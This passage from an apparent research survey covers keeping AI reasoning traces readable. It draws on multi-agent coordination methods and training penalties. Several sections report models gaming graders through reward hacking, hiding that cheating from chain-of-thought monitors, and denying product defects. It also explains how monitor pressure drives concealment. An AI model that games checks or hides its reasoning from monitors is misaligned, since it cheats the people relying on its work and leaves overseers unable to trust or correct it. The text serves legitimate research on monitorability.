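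Nearly all tests of these methods use one piece of code with several random seeds, an easier test than the one originally proposed. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked how much this matters by training other-play agents with 22 variants of the code in a cooperative game called Yokai. They discarded the 11 variants whose agents played badly even with themselves. The remaining agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants. If this also holds for language models, sibling runs are a reasonable substitute for runs by another team using the same method. However, the study covered only one game and one method, and it provides little evidence about models with different pretraining.

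### Finding the symmetries

Other-play needs a list of symmetries, which is easy to write down for Hanabi but not for most tasks. *Expected Return Symmetries* describes a way to learn relabellings from the agents themselves. The method trains several agents by self-play, freezes them, and then searches for relabellings φ that keep J(φ(π)) as high as possible across these agents π. To make the search manageable in Hanabi, the researchers swap two actions and train a network to find the change in observations that goes with the swap. A relabelling found this way only has to turn one good way of playing into another, even if it isn't a true symmetry of the rules.

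Learned relabellings worked much better than the true symmetries for agents trained with independent PPO, a standard method. Cross-play scores in Hanabi averaged 4.02 without other-play, 8.61 with all 120 colour relabellings and 21.64 with 11 learned ones, while self-play scores stayed close to 24. The learned relabellings presumably disrupted conventions that colour shuffling leaves intact.

The method was much less successful in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. Cross-play scores rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play scores fell from 162.33 to 27.81, so the gap between them narrowed mainly because self-play got worse. *Expected Return Symmetries* also reports that the method still can't solve the game with two levers and two rounds, since no relabelling of levers turns "repeat" into "switch".

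In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found that agents can sometimes respect a game's symmetries without being given a list of them. Reinforcement learning often includes an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping one's choices varied. Suppose two players each choose A, B or C. They score 2 if both choose A or both choose B, −2 if one chooses A and the other B, and 1 if either chooses C. With a small bonus, some runs settle on A and others on B, so agents paired across runs average 0. With a large enough bonus, committing to A or B is no longer worthwhile, and every run treats the two alike. Forkel and colleagues proved that, under idealised training, every game of this general kind has a threshold bonus above which all runs converge to the same policy.

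The bonus also makes agents play more randomly, so after training the researchers have them always take their most probable action. In Hanabi, plain independent PPO with a bonus weight of 0.05 then achieved better cross-play between seeds than all the earlier specialised methods. In Yokai, however, a bonus large enough to make every run agree produced an extremely poor policy.

*DICE* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, using entropy regularisation to help agents settle on compatible behaviour. When two Qwen3-4B models with fixed weights played a text version of Hanabi, removing the regularisation lowered their score by 23.5%. This is the closest existing test on language models, but it measured how well the models coordinated their moves, not whether an outsider could read their reasoning.

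### Shuffling coined words in a trace

In a reasoning trace, the partner is the same model at a later point. Software could stop the model partway, relabel what it has written and let it continue from the relabelled text. Training with every word relabelled would teach the model to stop relying on its trace, because English words are arbitrary too and other-play doesn't distinguish conventions that outsiders share from private ones. In the robot puzzle, suppose the software shuffles "north", "east", "south" and "west" between the writing and the reading. A model that uses the words in their ordinary sense is then right one time in four, the same as a model with a private code.

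The shuffling would therefore have to leave established words alone and apply only to usages that the model coined in training. If the software swapped "marble" and "lantern" halfway through a scheduling trace, a model that relied on their learned meanings would get no reward. But if the trace had opened with "I'll call rejected days marble and the next candidate lantern," the swap would change the definition along with every later use, and the trace would still work. Training with such swaps would favour plain words or labels that the trace defines, both of which an outsider could read.

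The main difficulty is finding the coined usages. "Marble" stands out in a trace about meetings, but "scoreboard" and "watchers" did not stand out in o3's traces. These words also have ordinary uses, and swapping them there would damage the trace. Some conventions would also survive the swaps, as the rule about the fifth card did in Hanabi. For example, a model could put rejected days on the odd-numbered lines, or use any coined word at all to mean "give up on this branch".

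The search for symmetries might be more useful as a diagnostic than as a training method. One variant in *Expected Return Symmetries* searches for the relabelling that makes two separately trained agents play best together. Applied to traces, it would search for a dictionary that makes one run's traces useful to another run's model. For two private codes in the robot puzzle, there are only 24 possible dictionaries, and the right one would raise the reader's score from 0.25 on average to 1. If a dictionary restored real models' ability to use each other's traces, that would be strong evidence that the models differed in arbitrary labels rather than in skill. The number of possible dictionaries grows quickly with the number of coined labels, reaching about 3.6 million for ten.

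### Off-belief learning: fixing how agents interpret the past

Other-play tries to make agents robust to a partner's conventions. The later *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) prevents conventions from forming by controlling what agents infer from each other's actions. It trains each agent to act as if a fixed base policy π₀ had taken all past actions and the new policy π₁ would take all future ones.

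Let h be everything a player has seen so far, and let s be a full state of the game, including the hidden cards, that is consistent with h. The value of an action a is

Q(a | h) = Σ_s P(s | h, π₀) · [ r(s, a) + V₁(s, a) ]

where r is the immediate reward and V₁ is the expected later reward if everyone follows π₁. The new policy then chooses actions with probability

π₁(a | h) ∝ exp( Q(a | h) / T )

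so that at a low temperature T it nearly always takes the best one. In ordinary self-play, the probability of s would depend on the partner's current habits, which are themselves changing in response to the player's. Here it depends only on π₀, which never changes.

The simplest base policy acts at random. A random player is just as likely to hint "green" whether or not the green card is playable, so the hint conveys only that the card is green. The researchers call a policy that relies on this kind of information grounded.

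A small game illustrates off-belief learning. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Self-play agents used the lamp. In cross-play they scored +10 about half the time and −10 the rest, because some had learned that "on" meant dog and others that it meant cat. Off-belief agents ignored the lamp because a random Alice would switch it on equally often for either animal. They removed the barrier instead and scored 5 with every partner.

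For any base policy π₀ and temperature, exactly one off-belief policy exists, which explains why separate runs agree. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. Fixed beliefs determine the best last move, which determines the best move before it, and so on back to the start. In Hanabi, where exact calculation is impossible, "Off-Belief Learning" trains a network to guess the hidden cards as if π₀ had been playing, then simulates the next moves from those guesses.

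A grounded policy misses some sensible inferences, such as that a partner probably gave a hint for a reason. Training in levels restores these inferences. Level 2 uses the level 1 policy as its base, level 3 uses level 2, and so on. A level 1 partner tends to point out useful cards, so a level 2 player treats a hinted card as probably useful. The hint gets this added meaning from reasoning about a known policy instead of from an accident of training.

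The advantage over other-play was largest with three players. The scores are averages over ten runs of each method, with cross-play teams drawn from three different runs. The last column shows the score with agents trained to imitate people's games.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With imitators of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |
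| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 22.71 | 22.50 | 14.09 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.19 | 22.85 | 13.96 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.38 | 23.02 | 13.88 |

Level 1 agents scored about 3.5 points lower in self-play than other-play agents, but their scores barely fell with unfamiliar partners. By level 4, they had made up most of the self-play gap. Better cross-play didn't always bring better scores with the human imitators. In three-player games, scores with the imitators stopped rising after level 2, well below the 17.46 that the imitators achieved among themselves, although in two-player games they kept rising through level 4.

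Off-belief learning guarantees a single policy only when players take turns. Simultaneous moves can be converted into turns, but the order chosen can change the result. In the cat-and-dog game, separate runs began to diverge at higher levels because small errors in rare situations grew from level to level. Unlike people, the agents also can't develop new conventions with a partner during a game.

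### A reader from before reinforcement learning

A random base policy would be useless for reasoning traces, because a reader should ignore a trace written at random. Hanabi's rules guarantee that a card hinted as green is green, but nothing guarantees that a model which writes "north" has found that the robot faces north. A trace is more like Alice's lamp than her barrier, since its words inform the reader only if the writer uses them as the reader expects.

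The natural base is the model before reinforcement learning, when its use of words still comes mostly from people. The reader would then give each word only the meaning it had at that stage. In the simplest version, developers would freeze a copy of this model and reward the writer when the copy reaches the right answer from the writer's trace. In the notation for cross-reading, they would maximise J(w, r₀) instead of J(w, w), where r₀ is the frozen copy.

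The frozen reader nearly always takes "north" to mean north, so a writer that used the word to mean east would almost never be rewarded, however long training lasted. The reader also couldn't tell from "marble" which days the writer had ruled out, so the writer would have to say so in words the reader already knew. Vaduguru and colleagues trained a listener on human descriptions and then froze it, which had a similar effect on a speaker's short messages. They didn't apply the idea to reasoning.

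The software would have to hand over to the frozen reader at unpredictable points before the writer has finished, because a reader given the complete trace could copy the answer from the last line. Giving the trained model a plain-English gloss of its trace wouldn't help if it could still reread the original. Hu and colleagues note a similar problem in games, where ordinary agents still develop conventions if they merely receive grounded beliefs as an extra input.

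The frozen reader is probably also less capable, so on a hard problem it may fail even with a perfectly clear trace. The writer would then have to spell out every step or would get no reward. A partial remedy, based on the levels, is to freeze a copy of the improved model once the writer has learned to be clear to the first reader, and use that copy as the next reader. The new reader could infer omitted steps from what the earlier model would normally have written, so the writer could use shorthand. But small errors could build up over many rounds, as they did in the cat-and-dog game, and cause the kind of drift the method was meant to prevent. Developers could keep every frozen reader to check whether the first could still follow the last writer.

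### Varied partners and varied tasks

An agent that always practises with one partner can depend on that partner's habits. A common remedy is to train it with a pool of partners P and maximise its average score, the mean of J(π, πᵢ) over the partners πᵢ in P. In fictitious co-play (FCP), the pool consists of self-play agents saved at different stages of their training. This teaches an agent to adapt to what its partner does, but only if the pool covers the strategies it will meet later. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents in Hanabi and got low cross-play scores. In hindsight, this didn't surprise them, because training with a population doesn't lead agents to the 0.9 lever either.

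*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) varied the tasks instead. In a small game, two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and score by entering different green squares. Self-play on one fixed grid produces a habit such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails when the partner has learned the reverse. The researchers kept self-play but moved the agents and the green squares at the start of each game. An agent trained this way scored 0.931 with new partners on the fixed grid, which it had never seen, while the best possible player would have scored 0.955.

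They then trained agents on Overcooked, using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchen layouts. On the five standard kitchens, agents trained on varied layouts cooperated with new partners better than agents trained on those kitchens, including FCP agents. On 100 new kitchens, the FCP agents scored zero, as did agents trained with E3T, the leading method for single kitchens, which adds randomness to the partner's play. Jha and colleagues think agents trained on one kitchen learn a sequence of moves, such as going to the third cell from the left, whereas agents trained on varied kitchens learn the structure of the task.

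Eighty people also played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The agents with varied training scored higher than FCP agents but lower than E3T, which had practised in those kitchens. But people rated them as better partners than E3T, and they collided with people less often. Avoiding collisions is a habit that works with any partner. High cross-play scores alone don't show that agents have learned such habits, because all the runs might have learned the same arbitrary rule, such as always circling the kitchen clockwise. To check for this, the researchers also paired agents trained by different algorithms, and varied training did best there too.

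The Hanabi agent R3D2 is a further sign that self-play doesn't always produce private conventions. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports that R3D2, trained only by self-play, scored about as well in cross-play between three seeds as in self-play. R3D2 also cooperated better with agents trained by other methods than earlier agents did.

For traces, the first version of this idea would replace the single frozen reader with a pool of readers. The software would pick one at random each time and reward the writer if that reader solved the problem. The pool could include models with private codes. Suppose half the readers in the robot puzzle use the four direction words in their ordinary sense and the rest each use one of the 24 codes at random. A writer that uses English scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, while one with a random code scores 0.25 on average. English scores higher because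 it is the only code that many of the readers share. The lever game has no such shared convention, which may be why mixed partners helped so little there. But if all the readers came from one company's models, they might also share conventions such as "illusions" and "vantage".

The benefit of varied tasks is less clear. Developers already train reasoning models on many kinds of problem, and the worst of Claude Mythos 5's illegible reasoning came from a single card puzzle. This fits the idea that long practice on one task encourages a special notation. Similarly, extra training on one Overcooked kitchen made agents cooperate better with unfamiliar partners there but perform worse in new kitchens. Changing the card puzzle's rules between attempts might make such a notation less useful.

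However, a word for "ruled out", such as "marble", is useful in nearly every problem, so varied tasks would give a model more chances to use it. In Overcooked, a convention about the third cell from the left stops working when the kitchen changes, but "marble" would still work in a new problem. Variety should therefore suppress task-specific notation more than general reasoning vocabulary, such as the words OpenAI's models use across many settings.

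Developers could also train the reader on many writers, as Muglich and colleagues did in Hanabi, which avoids any loss of reward from constraining the writer. For traces, developers would train a monitor on the output of many separate runs. The monitor would work on a new model only if that model's conventions resembled ones in the monitor's training data.

### Staying close to human play

The most direct way to make agents understandable to people is to train them on human behavior. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a network to imitate the players in about 240,000 two-player Hanabi games from an online platform. A standard next step is to use reinforcement learning to train an agent to play as well as possible with the imitator, but the imitator only roughly copies a person, and the agent learns odd moves that happen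 to work with it.

The researchers therefore kept the agent close to human play, using the rule

P(a) ∝ π_h(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ )

where π_h(a) is the probability that a person would take action a, Q(a) is the estimated score after taking it, and λ sets how strongly human habits count. Suppose people give a certain hint 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, but the unusual one is worth an extra point. With λ = 10 the agent gives the unusual hint 11% of the time, with λ = 1 it does so 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.1 almost always. If the two hints are equally good, the agent follows human habit whatever the value of λ. The rule therefore costs nothing in exactly the cases where the choice is arbitrary.

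The full method applied this idea three times. It first used search, which simulates possible continuations of a game, to turn the imitator into a range of stronger but still human-like players. It then trained an agent to cooperate with these players, adding a term λ · log π_h when the agent chose its moves. Finally, the agent searched again during real games, staying close to its trained policy to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

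In a test with 56 people of varied skill who had never played with their partners, teams averaged 17.18 with this agent, 16.73 with an agent trained only to cooperate with the imitator, and 14.54 with human experts. The difference between the two agents could easily be due to chance. In repeated games with experts, the regularised agent averaged 22.23 and the simpler one 21.21, but this difference was also not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.097). Both agents learned from human games, so most of the benefit may come from that data rather than from the regularisation. The researchers lacked the resources to test the three parts separately.

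They say the method's main limitation is that it needs so much human data. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* likewise calls for techniques that make better use of limited human data. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) replaces most of the data with an instruction in words. Its agents learned either of two common human strategies for Hanabi, depending on the instruction, and people who knew the instruction cooperated with the agents much more effectively. The equivalent for a reasoning model would be to specify a notation before training and give its monitors the same description. The notation would then not be private, even if it were as arbitrary as one the model developed itself.

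Human data is plentiful for ordinary language, so a pretrained model can stand in for π_h. Training would then penalize text to which the pretrained model assigns low probability. Such a penalty reduced the drift of Lazaridou and colleagues' captioning speaker but didn't prevent it. There is much less human text that shows the working behind very hard problems, so the pretrained model may approximate π_h less well there.

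An entropy bonus is the same penalty with a different target. Up to a constant, the entropy of a model's choices equals minus their KL divergence from a uniform distribution, so the bonus pulls the model towards choosing every option equally often. In Hanabi, which has a few dozen possible actions, this can stop agents from committing to an arbitrary signal. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, a strong pull towards uniform choices would produce gibberish, and a pull towards human text should be much safer.

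The penalty discourages a private code only if the pretrained model can tell that a word doesn't fit. Suppose the robot faces east and the model writes "north". If the pretrained model can follow the turns, it gives "east" a probability of 97% and "north" 1%, so the penalty is ln 97, or about 4.6 nats, higher for "north" than for "east". If the turns are too hard for it to follow, it gives each word 25%, and all 24 codes, including the English one, incur the same penalty. A frozen reader can discourage private codes without following the first half of the turns. It reads "north" literally, continues from the wrong heading and gets the wrong answer, so the writer gets no reward. The two methods could therefore differ most on the hardest problems.

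Comparing the two methods in Sullivan and Koller's experiment would take little compute or setup, since its models are small and its sibling runs already read one another's traces. The methods could also reduce reward by different amounts. In Hanabi, other-play greatly reduced private conventions while lowering the self-play score by less than 0.1 points, whereas the first level of off-belief learning lowered it by about three. Training the same small models once with a frozen reader and once with a penalty would show how much accuracy they lose when their traces are made readable.

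## Rewards and penalties applied to the trace itself

Rewarding a model when a frozen reader can use its trace is still a proposal. The rewards and penalties that developers already apply to traces are mostly simpler, such as a charge for length or a bonus for keeping to one language. With most of them, the reward for a trace z and answer y has the form

R(z, y) = c(y) + s(z)

where c(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and s(z) depends on the trace. Under outcome-only reward, s is zero. Otherwise, one of two equally successful traces can be worth more than the other. Whether this encourages private usage depends on which kind of trace scores better on s.

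### Length penalties

Developers penalise length because every token takes time and money to generate. In the simplest version, s(z) = −λ|z|, where |z| is the number of tokens and λ is the penalty per token. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes several refinements. Some penalise long responses less heavily, so that the model can still reason at length about hard questions. Others vary the penalty with the model's current accuracy, or state a target length in the prompt and reward the model for meeting it.

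A length penalty favours shorthand because articles, connecting phrases and restatements of the question do little to help the model reach the answer. A competent reader can usually restore them. But the same penalty can also favour private labels. Suppose a model uses a six-token phrase for "ruled out" 20 times in a long trace. Replacing it with "marble" saves five tokens each time, or 100 in total, while defining "marble" takes perhaps ten. With λ = 0.005, the label raises the reward by 0.5 and the definition lowers it by 0.05. An outsider needs the definition, but a model that has learned the word in training can do without it and gets a slightly higher reward by leaving it out.

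A model can also shorten its trace by skipping steps. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a run in which Llama-3.2-1B trained with this penalty and a λ of 0.005. By step 50, its average response to GSM8K problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy also fell on the other three sets of maths problems tested. Yet the measure the model was trained on, accuracy minus 0.005 per token, rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because cutting ten tokens counted as much as gaining five percentage points of accuracy.

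In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used a gentler penalty and measured readability as well as accuracy. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions, with eight responses to each, and penalized length only when all eight were correct. In those cases, responses up to the group's median length were not penalized, and the longest lost a full point. Another language model graded the traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, and the monitorability score was the geometric mean of the two grades.

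| Steps with the length penalty | GPQA Diamond: accuracy / score | MMLU-Pro: accuracy / score | AIME: accuracy / score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4% / 3.79 | 78.6% / 3.96 | 77.9% / 3.87 |
| 100 | 46.5% / 3.62 | 76.7% / 3.91 | 60.8% / 3.73 |
| 200 | 44.3% / 3.48 | 75.5% / 3.87 | 58.8% / 3.63 |

Accuracy and monitorability both fell on all three benchmarks. Accuracy fell most on AIME's maths problems, even though the penalty had applied only to science questions. In a separate test on GPQA questions, the median trace shrank from 681 tokens to 230.

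The combined score doesn't show whether the traces became more cryptic or just less complete. Anwar and colleagues describe the damage as lost coverage. If the legibility grade had stayed at 4, a score of 3.48 would correspond to a coverage grade of about 3.0. Roytburg and colleagues point out that a trace can be coherent line by line and still skip reasoning that only a strong model can fill in. Such gaps, like those in GPT-6 Astra's compact traces, aren't private conventions. So the experiments suggest that length penalties encourage omission. It is plausible that length penalties also encourage undefined labels, but this still needs testing, for example by giving the shortened traces to sibling runs and to strong readers from other model families.

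### Penalties on what the trace mentions

If a model is penalised for planning to cheat in its trace, it can avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning the plan, whether or not it still cheats. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* tested such a penalty in 2025. One model read another's traces and flagged reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task's grading, and its verdict became part of the reward. Light training produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but with heavier training, agents learned to keep cheating while hiding it from the monitor.

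Google has since reported an accidental case. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

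In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model mentioned hacks at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Anyone judging the first run by the wording of its traces would have concluded that the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more.

The model moved towards leaving the shortcut out of its trace rather than describing it in a new code. It could take the shortcut just as well without describing it. When a model does need the penalised wording to do its task, it can learn substitutes, as *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* found.

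Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises several incidents in which Anthropic, like Google, accidentally trained against the chain of thought. Redwood worries that a misleading trace can hide misbehaviour or make deliberate misbehaviour look accidental. If a developer uses such traces to start off the next model's reasoning, that model may inherit the problem. Redwood doesn't regard the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company's risk report relied little on monitoring traces.

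Keeping traces out of the grading removes the direct pressure on them, but they may still become less useful to monitors. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other ways this can happen. One is that a single model writes both the trace and the graded answer, so habits it learns for the answer can spread to the trace.

Traces can also become misleading when the reward covers only the outcome. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained a small Qwen model on hard maths problems with a flawed checker that accepted any negative number. Even with no penalty on its trace, the model learned to write plausible working, including correct intermediate steps, and then exploit the checker's flaw in its final answer. The monitor's accuracy dropped sharply, whereas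 in Google's comparison run open mentions of the shortcut held steady. If a model doesn't mention a shortcut, that therefore doesn't prove training penalised such mentions.

Frontier models in one study had little control over their traces, which might limit what they could hide there, but later models have done better. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models with instructions such as to reason only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. No frontier model complied in more than 15.4% of its traces, and in one small open model, compliance fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Cheng notes that the more recent Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control of its traces, and that outsiders discovered this only after its release because the test didn't exist before.

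Low compliance with style instructions also does little to stop a training penalty from changing the trace. A model that can't change its style on request may still change it when thousands of updates reinforce the new style. OpenAI accepts that direct pressure could make traces less monitorable even if controllability stays low, and says it has committed not to apply such pressure to the traces of its frontier reasoning models.

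### Anchors to human language

DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward to R1's training after R1-Zero had mixed languages. Here s(z) is the proportion of words in the trace that are in the target language, so if the target is English, a 100-word trace with 90 English words scores 0.9. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the reward made traces more readable but slightly reduced performance.

This reward measures which language a trace uses, not what its words mean. In "Marble Tue, lantern Wed", the words "marble" and "lantern" would not lower the reward, since both are English. The reward could even encourage private labels. If a model has been using a Chinese word in its dictionary sense for something with no short English name, it now has to find an English substitute, which may be more arbitrary. The reward is therefore good at making a trace readable to someone who knows only one language,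 but it does little to prevent private conventions.

A KL penalty applies to word choice more generally. Developers often subtract β · D(π ‖ π₀) from the expected reward, where π₀ is the model at the start of reinforcement learning and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose π₀ would write "marble" for "ruled out" with probability 1 in 10,000, and the trained model always does so. The first "marble" in a trace then adds about ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, to the divergence. If β is 0.04, as in the Llama run with the length penalty, this lowers the reward by 0.37, as much as losing 37 percentage points of accuracy. If β is 0.001, the reduction is equivalent to less than one percentage point. Later uses in the same trace lower the reward less, because π₀ can assign the word a higher probability after earlier uses.

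A strong penalty can therefore outweigh the benefit of a useful but odd label, while a weak one mainly discourages labels that bring no benefit. The penalty should also counteract chance changes in wording by pulling the model back towards its original habits when two wordings work equally well. But it gives little protection on problems that the starting model can't follow. DAPO, the method in Sullivan and Koller's runs, normally omits the penalty, so those runs don't show what effect it would have.

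Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning is a third kind of anchor. After a round of reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek collected successful traces and discarded those that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on the remaining traces and other data, and then resumed reinforcement learning.

How well this works depends on the filter. Suppose 30% of the successful traces use a private code and the filter catches two-thirds of them. Out of every 100 traces, 70 plain and 10 coded ones remain, so the coded share falls to 12.5%. But a filter that checks for mixed languages or awkward formatting would miss a fluent sentence with a private meaning, such as "Mike has a hat" in Lazaridou's experiments. Fine-tuning would then teach that meaning to the next model and might spread it to models that would never have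 developed it themselves. Models fine-tuned on the same filtered traces could also interpret each other's traces correctly when outsiders could not.

Jose's scores for R1-Zero and R1 can't show how much the fine-tuning helped because the host was faulty. Cross-reading before and after each round could show this, especially with readers from another model family.

### Rewards for being understood

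A more direct approach is to reward text that a particular reader can use. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had a large model, the prover, write solutions to school maths problems. A much smaller model, the verifier, learned to judge whether the solutions were correct. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions.

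Training only for correct answers instead made solutions harder for people to check, but it also produced higher accuracy than the game did. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference in accuracy a "legibility tax". They measured it on solutions written for a reader. A hidden trace on a research problem is much longer and contains abandoned attempts, so the difference could be larger or smaller there.

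Later attempts to reward traces for helping a monitor reach the right verdict were less successful. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found only limited and inconsistent gains. Anwar and colleagues suggest that a verdict of right or wrong gives the model too little information about how to change its trace. The method also requires labelled examples of the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect, and developers can't label kinds of misbehaviour they haven't thought of.

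Both papers by Anwar and colleagues therefore use an objective that needs neither a monitor nor labels. It rewards the trace for carrying information about the output, including any text or code in the answer. For each prompt x, the model writes n traces z₁, …, zₙ and their outputs y₁, …, yₙ. Attempt i then earns

rᵢ = (1/|yᵢ|) · [ ln π(yᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln( (1/n) Σₖ π(yᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

where |yᵢ| is the length of the output. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own trace with how likely it is, on average, after any of the n traces. Averaged over many attempts, the part in square brackets estimates the mutual information between trace and output, meaning how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known.

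Suppose the model makes four attempts to schedule Ana's meeting, and one attempt ends in "Wednesday". If that answer has probability 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.3 and the bracket is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1 nats. If the answer has probability 0.9 after all four traces, the bracket is zero. The objective rewards a trace only for what distinguishes its output from the others, so it provides little signal when every attempt ends the same way.

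The earlier paper adds this reward to ordinary reinforcement learning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* instead applies it afterwards, in a separate stage that doesn't reward correct answers. This stage caps each group's rewards at the 75th percentile to concentrate training on the least informative traces. In every matched comparison, both average and worst-case monitorability were better with the cap than without it.

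The later method also limits how far the model's interpretation of a trace can change. It requires the average divergence between the new model's outputs and the original model's outputs, given the same prompt and trace, to stay within a budget ε. The divergence is the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ_y π(y | x, z)² / π₀(y | x, z) − 1

which grows very quickly when the new model favours something the original considered unlikely. In the robot puzzle, suppose the original model takes "north" to mean north with probability 0.97 and each other heading with probability 0.01. If the new model gives 0.97 to east instead, χ² is about 93. With a budget of 1, the new model could reinterpret only about one trace in a hundred in this way.

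Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models with deliberately degraded traces. One was GPT-OSS-120B after 200 training steps with the length penalty. With ε = 1, the method recovered 56% of the monitorability lost on GPQA Diamond while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME, also keeping most of the reduction in length.

The second was a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote short programs. It had learned to pass the tests it could see, fail a hidden one and conceal this from a monitor. The third was a version of GPT-OSS-120B for customer support. It had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects, and then from documents about monitoring to make its reasons harder to detect. The table shows the results for these two models.

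| Measure | Degraded model | Trained without the divergence limit | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs: passes every test | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Programs: passes only the visible tests | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Programs: cheating the monitor catches | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Programs: false alarms | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |
| Support: denies a defect | 55.6% | 0% | 24.5% |
| Support: denials the monitor catches | 39.5% | No denials to catch | 93.1% |

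The model that wrote programs improved mainly by cheating less. The monitor also caught a larger share of the remaining cheating, but still missed more than 60% of it. Without the divergence limit, the customer-support model stopped denying defects altogether, so the limit also held back a desirable change in behaviour.

### Informative traces and readable traces

A trace can be informative about the answer without being readable to people. The formula uses the model's own probabilities, so it measures the information that this model can extract. All 24 codes in the robot puzzle would earn the same reward if the model read each as well as it wrote it. Like self-play, the objective trains the model to communicate better with itself.

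Anwar and colleagues' earlier paper proves that nonzero mutual information between trace and output is necessary but not sufficient for the trace to help predict a property of the output. The paper also identifies two reasons why a real monitor can do worse than an ideal one. The monitor may be unable to predict from the trace what the model will do, or it may predict this correctly but misjudge whether it counts as misbehaviour. A private convention causes the first problem. In theory, a monitor that predicts outputs with the model's own policy avoids this problem, because it interprets the trace exactly as the model does.

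The earlier paper also found an actual case of high mutual information without readability. In experiments that pressured a small model to mislead a monitor, the run with by far the highest mutual information produced traces that the monitor couldn't decode. The model's accuracy collapsed, so the code was of little practical use, but the objective had clearly failed to prevent it, as the paper acknowledges.

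The divergence limit in the later paper reduces this risk by penalizing new meanings for old traces. Like off-belief learning, it keeps the interpretation of a message close to a fixed reference. But the reference here is the model at the start of the new stage, after any earlier reinforcement learning. If that model already used "marble" for "ruled out", the limit would help preserve the convention, and the reward for information might lead the model to use it more. The limit also applies only to outputs that follow a complete trace, so a model could change the meaning of "marble" partway through a trace without penalty, as long as the trace ended with a plain conclusion that led to the same output.

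The experiment with the program-writing model included a test of whether new codes had appeared. Anwar and colleagues gave the retrained model's traces to the original, degraded model, which then wrote the programs. Its programs passed every test 47.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the retrained model itself and 12.0% for the degraded model with its own traces. This was in effect cross-reading with an earlier checkpoint. Since the older model used the retrained model's traces almost equally well, those traces can't have depended much on conventions learned in the new stage. Both models could still have shared a convention that neither a person nor a model from another family would understand.

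Tests with outside monitors partly address this. Anwar and colleagues applied the method to a small DeepSeek model whose traces had not been deliberately degraded, then had GPT-4.1-nano read partial traces and predict whether the response would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe responses equal weight, rose from 60.5% to 70.2% on one safety benchmark and by 3 to 5 points on the other two. A second outside monitor also improved on all three. Other models could therefore use the new information, at least for this kind of prediction.

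Legibility grades are less helpful here because they were almost perfect even when training rewarded only the task. In the earlier paper's programming task, a grading model gave those traces 4.00 out of 4 for legibility, compared with 3.99 when training also included the monitor and mutual-information rewards. Coverage rose from 0.81 to 2.60 with the added rewards. The traces from task-only training were easy to follow but omitted most of what led to the output, so a developer who checked only legibility would have missed the problem.

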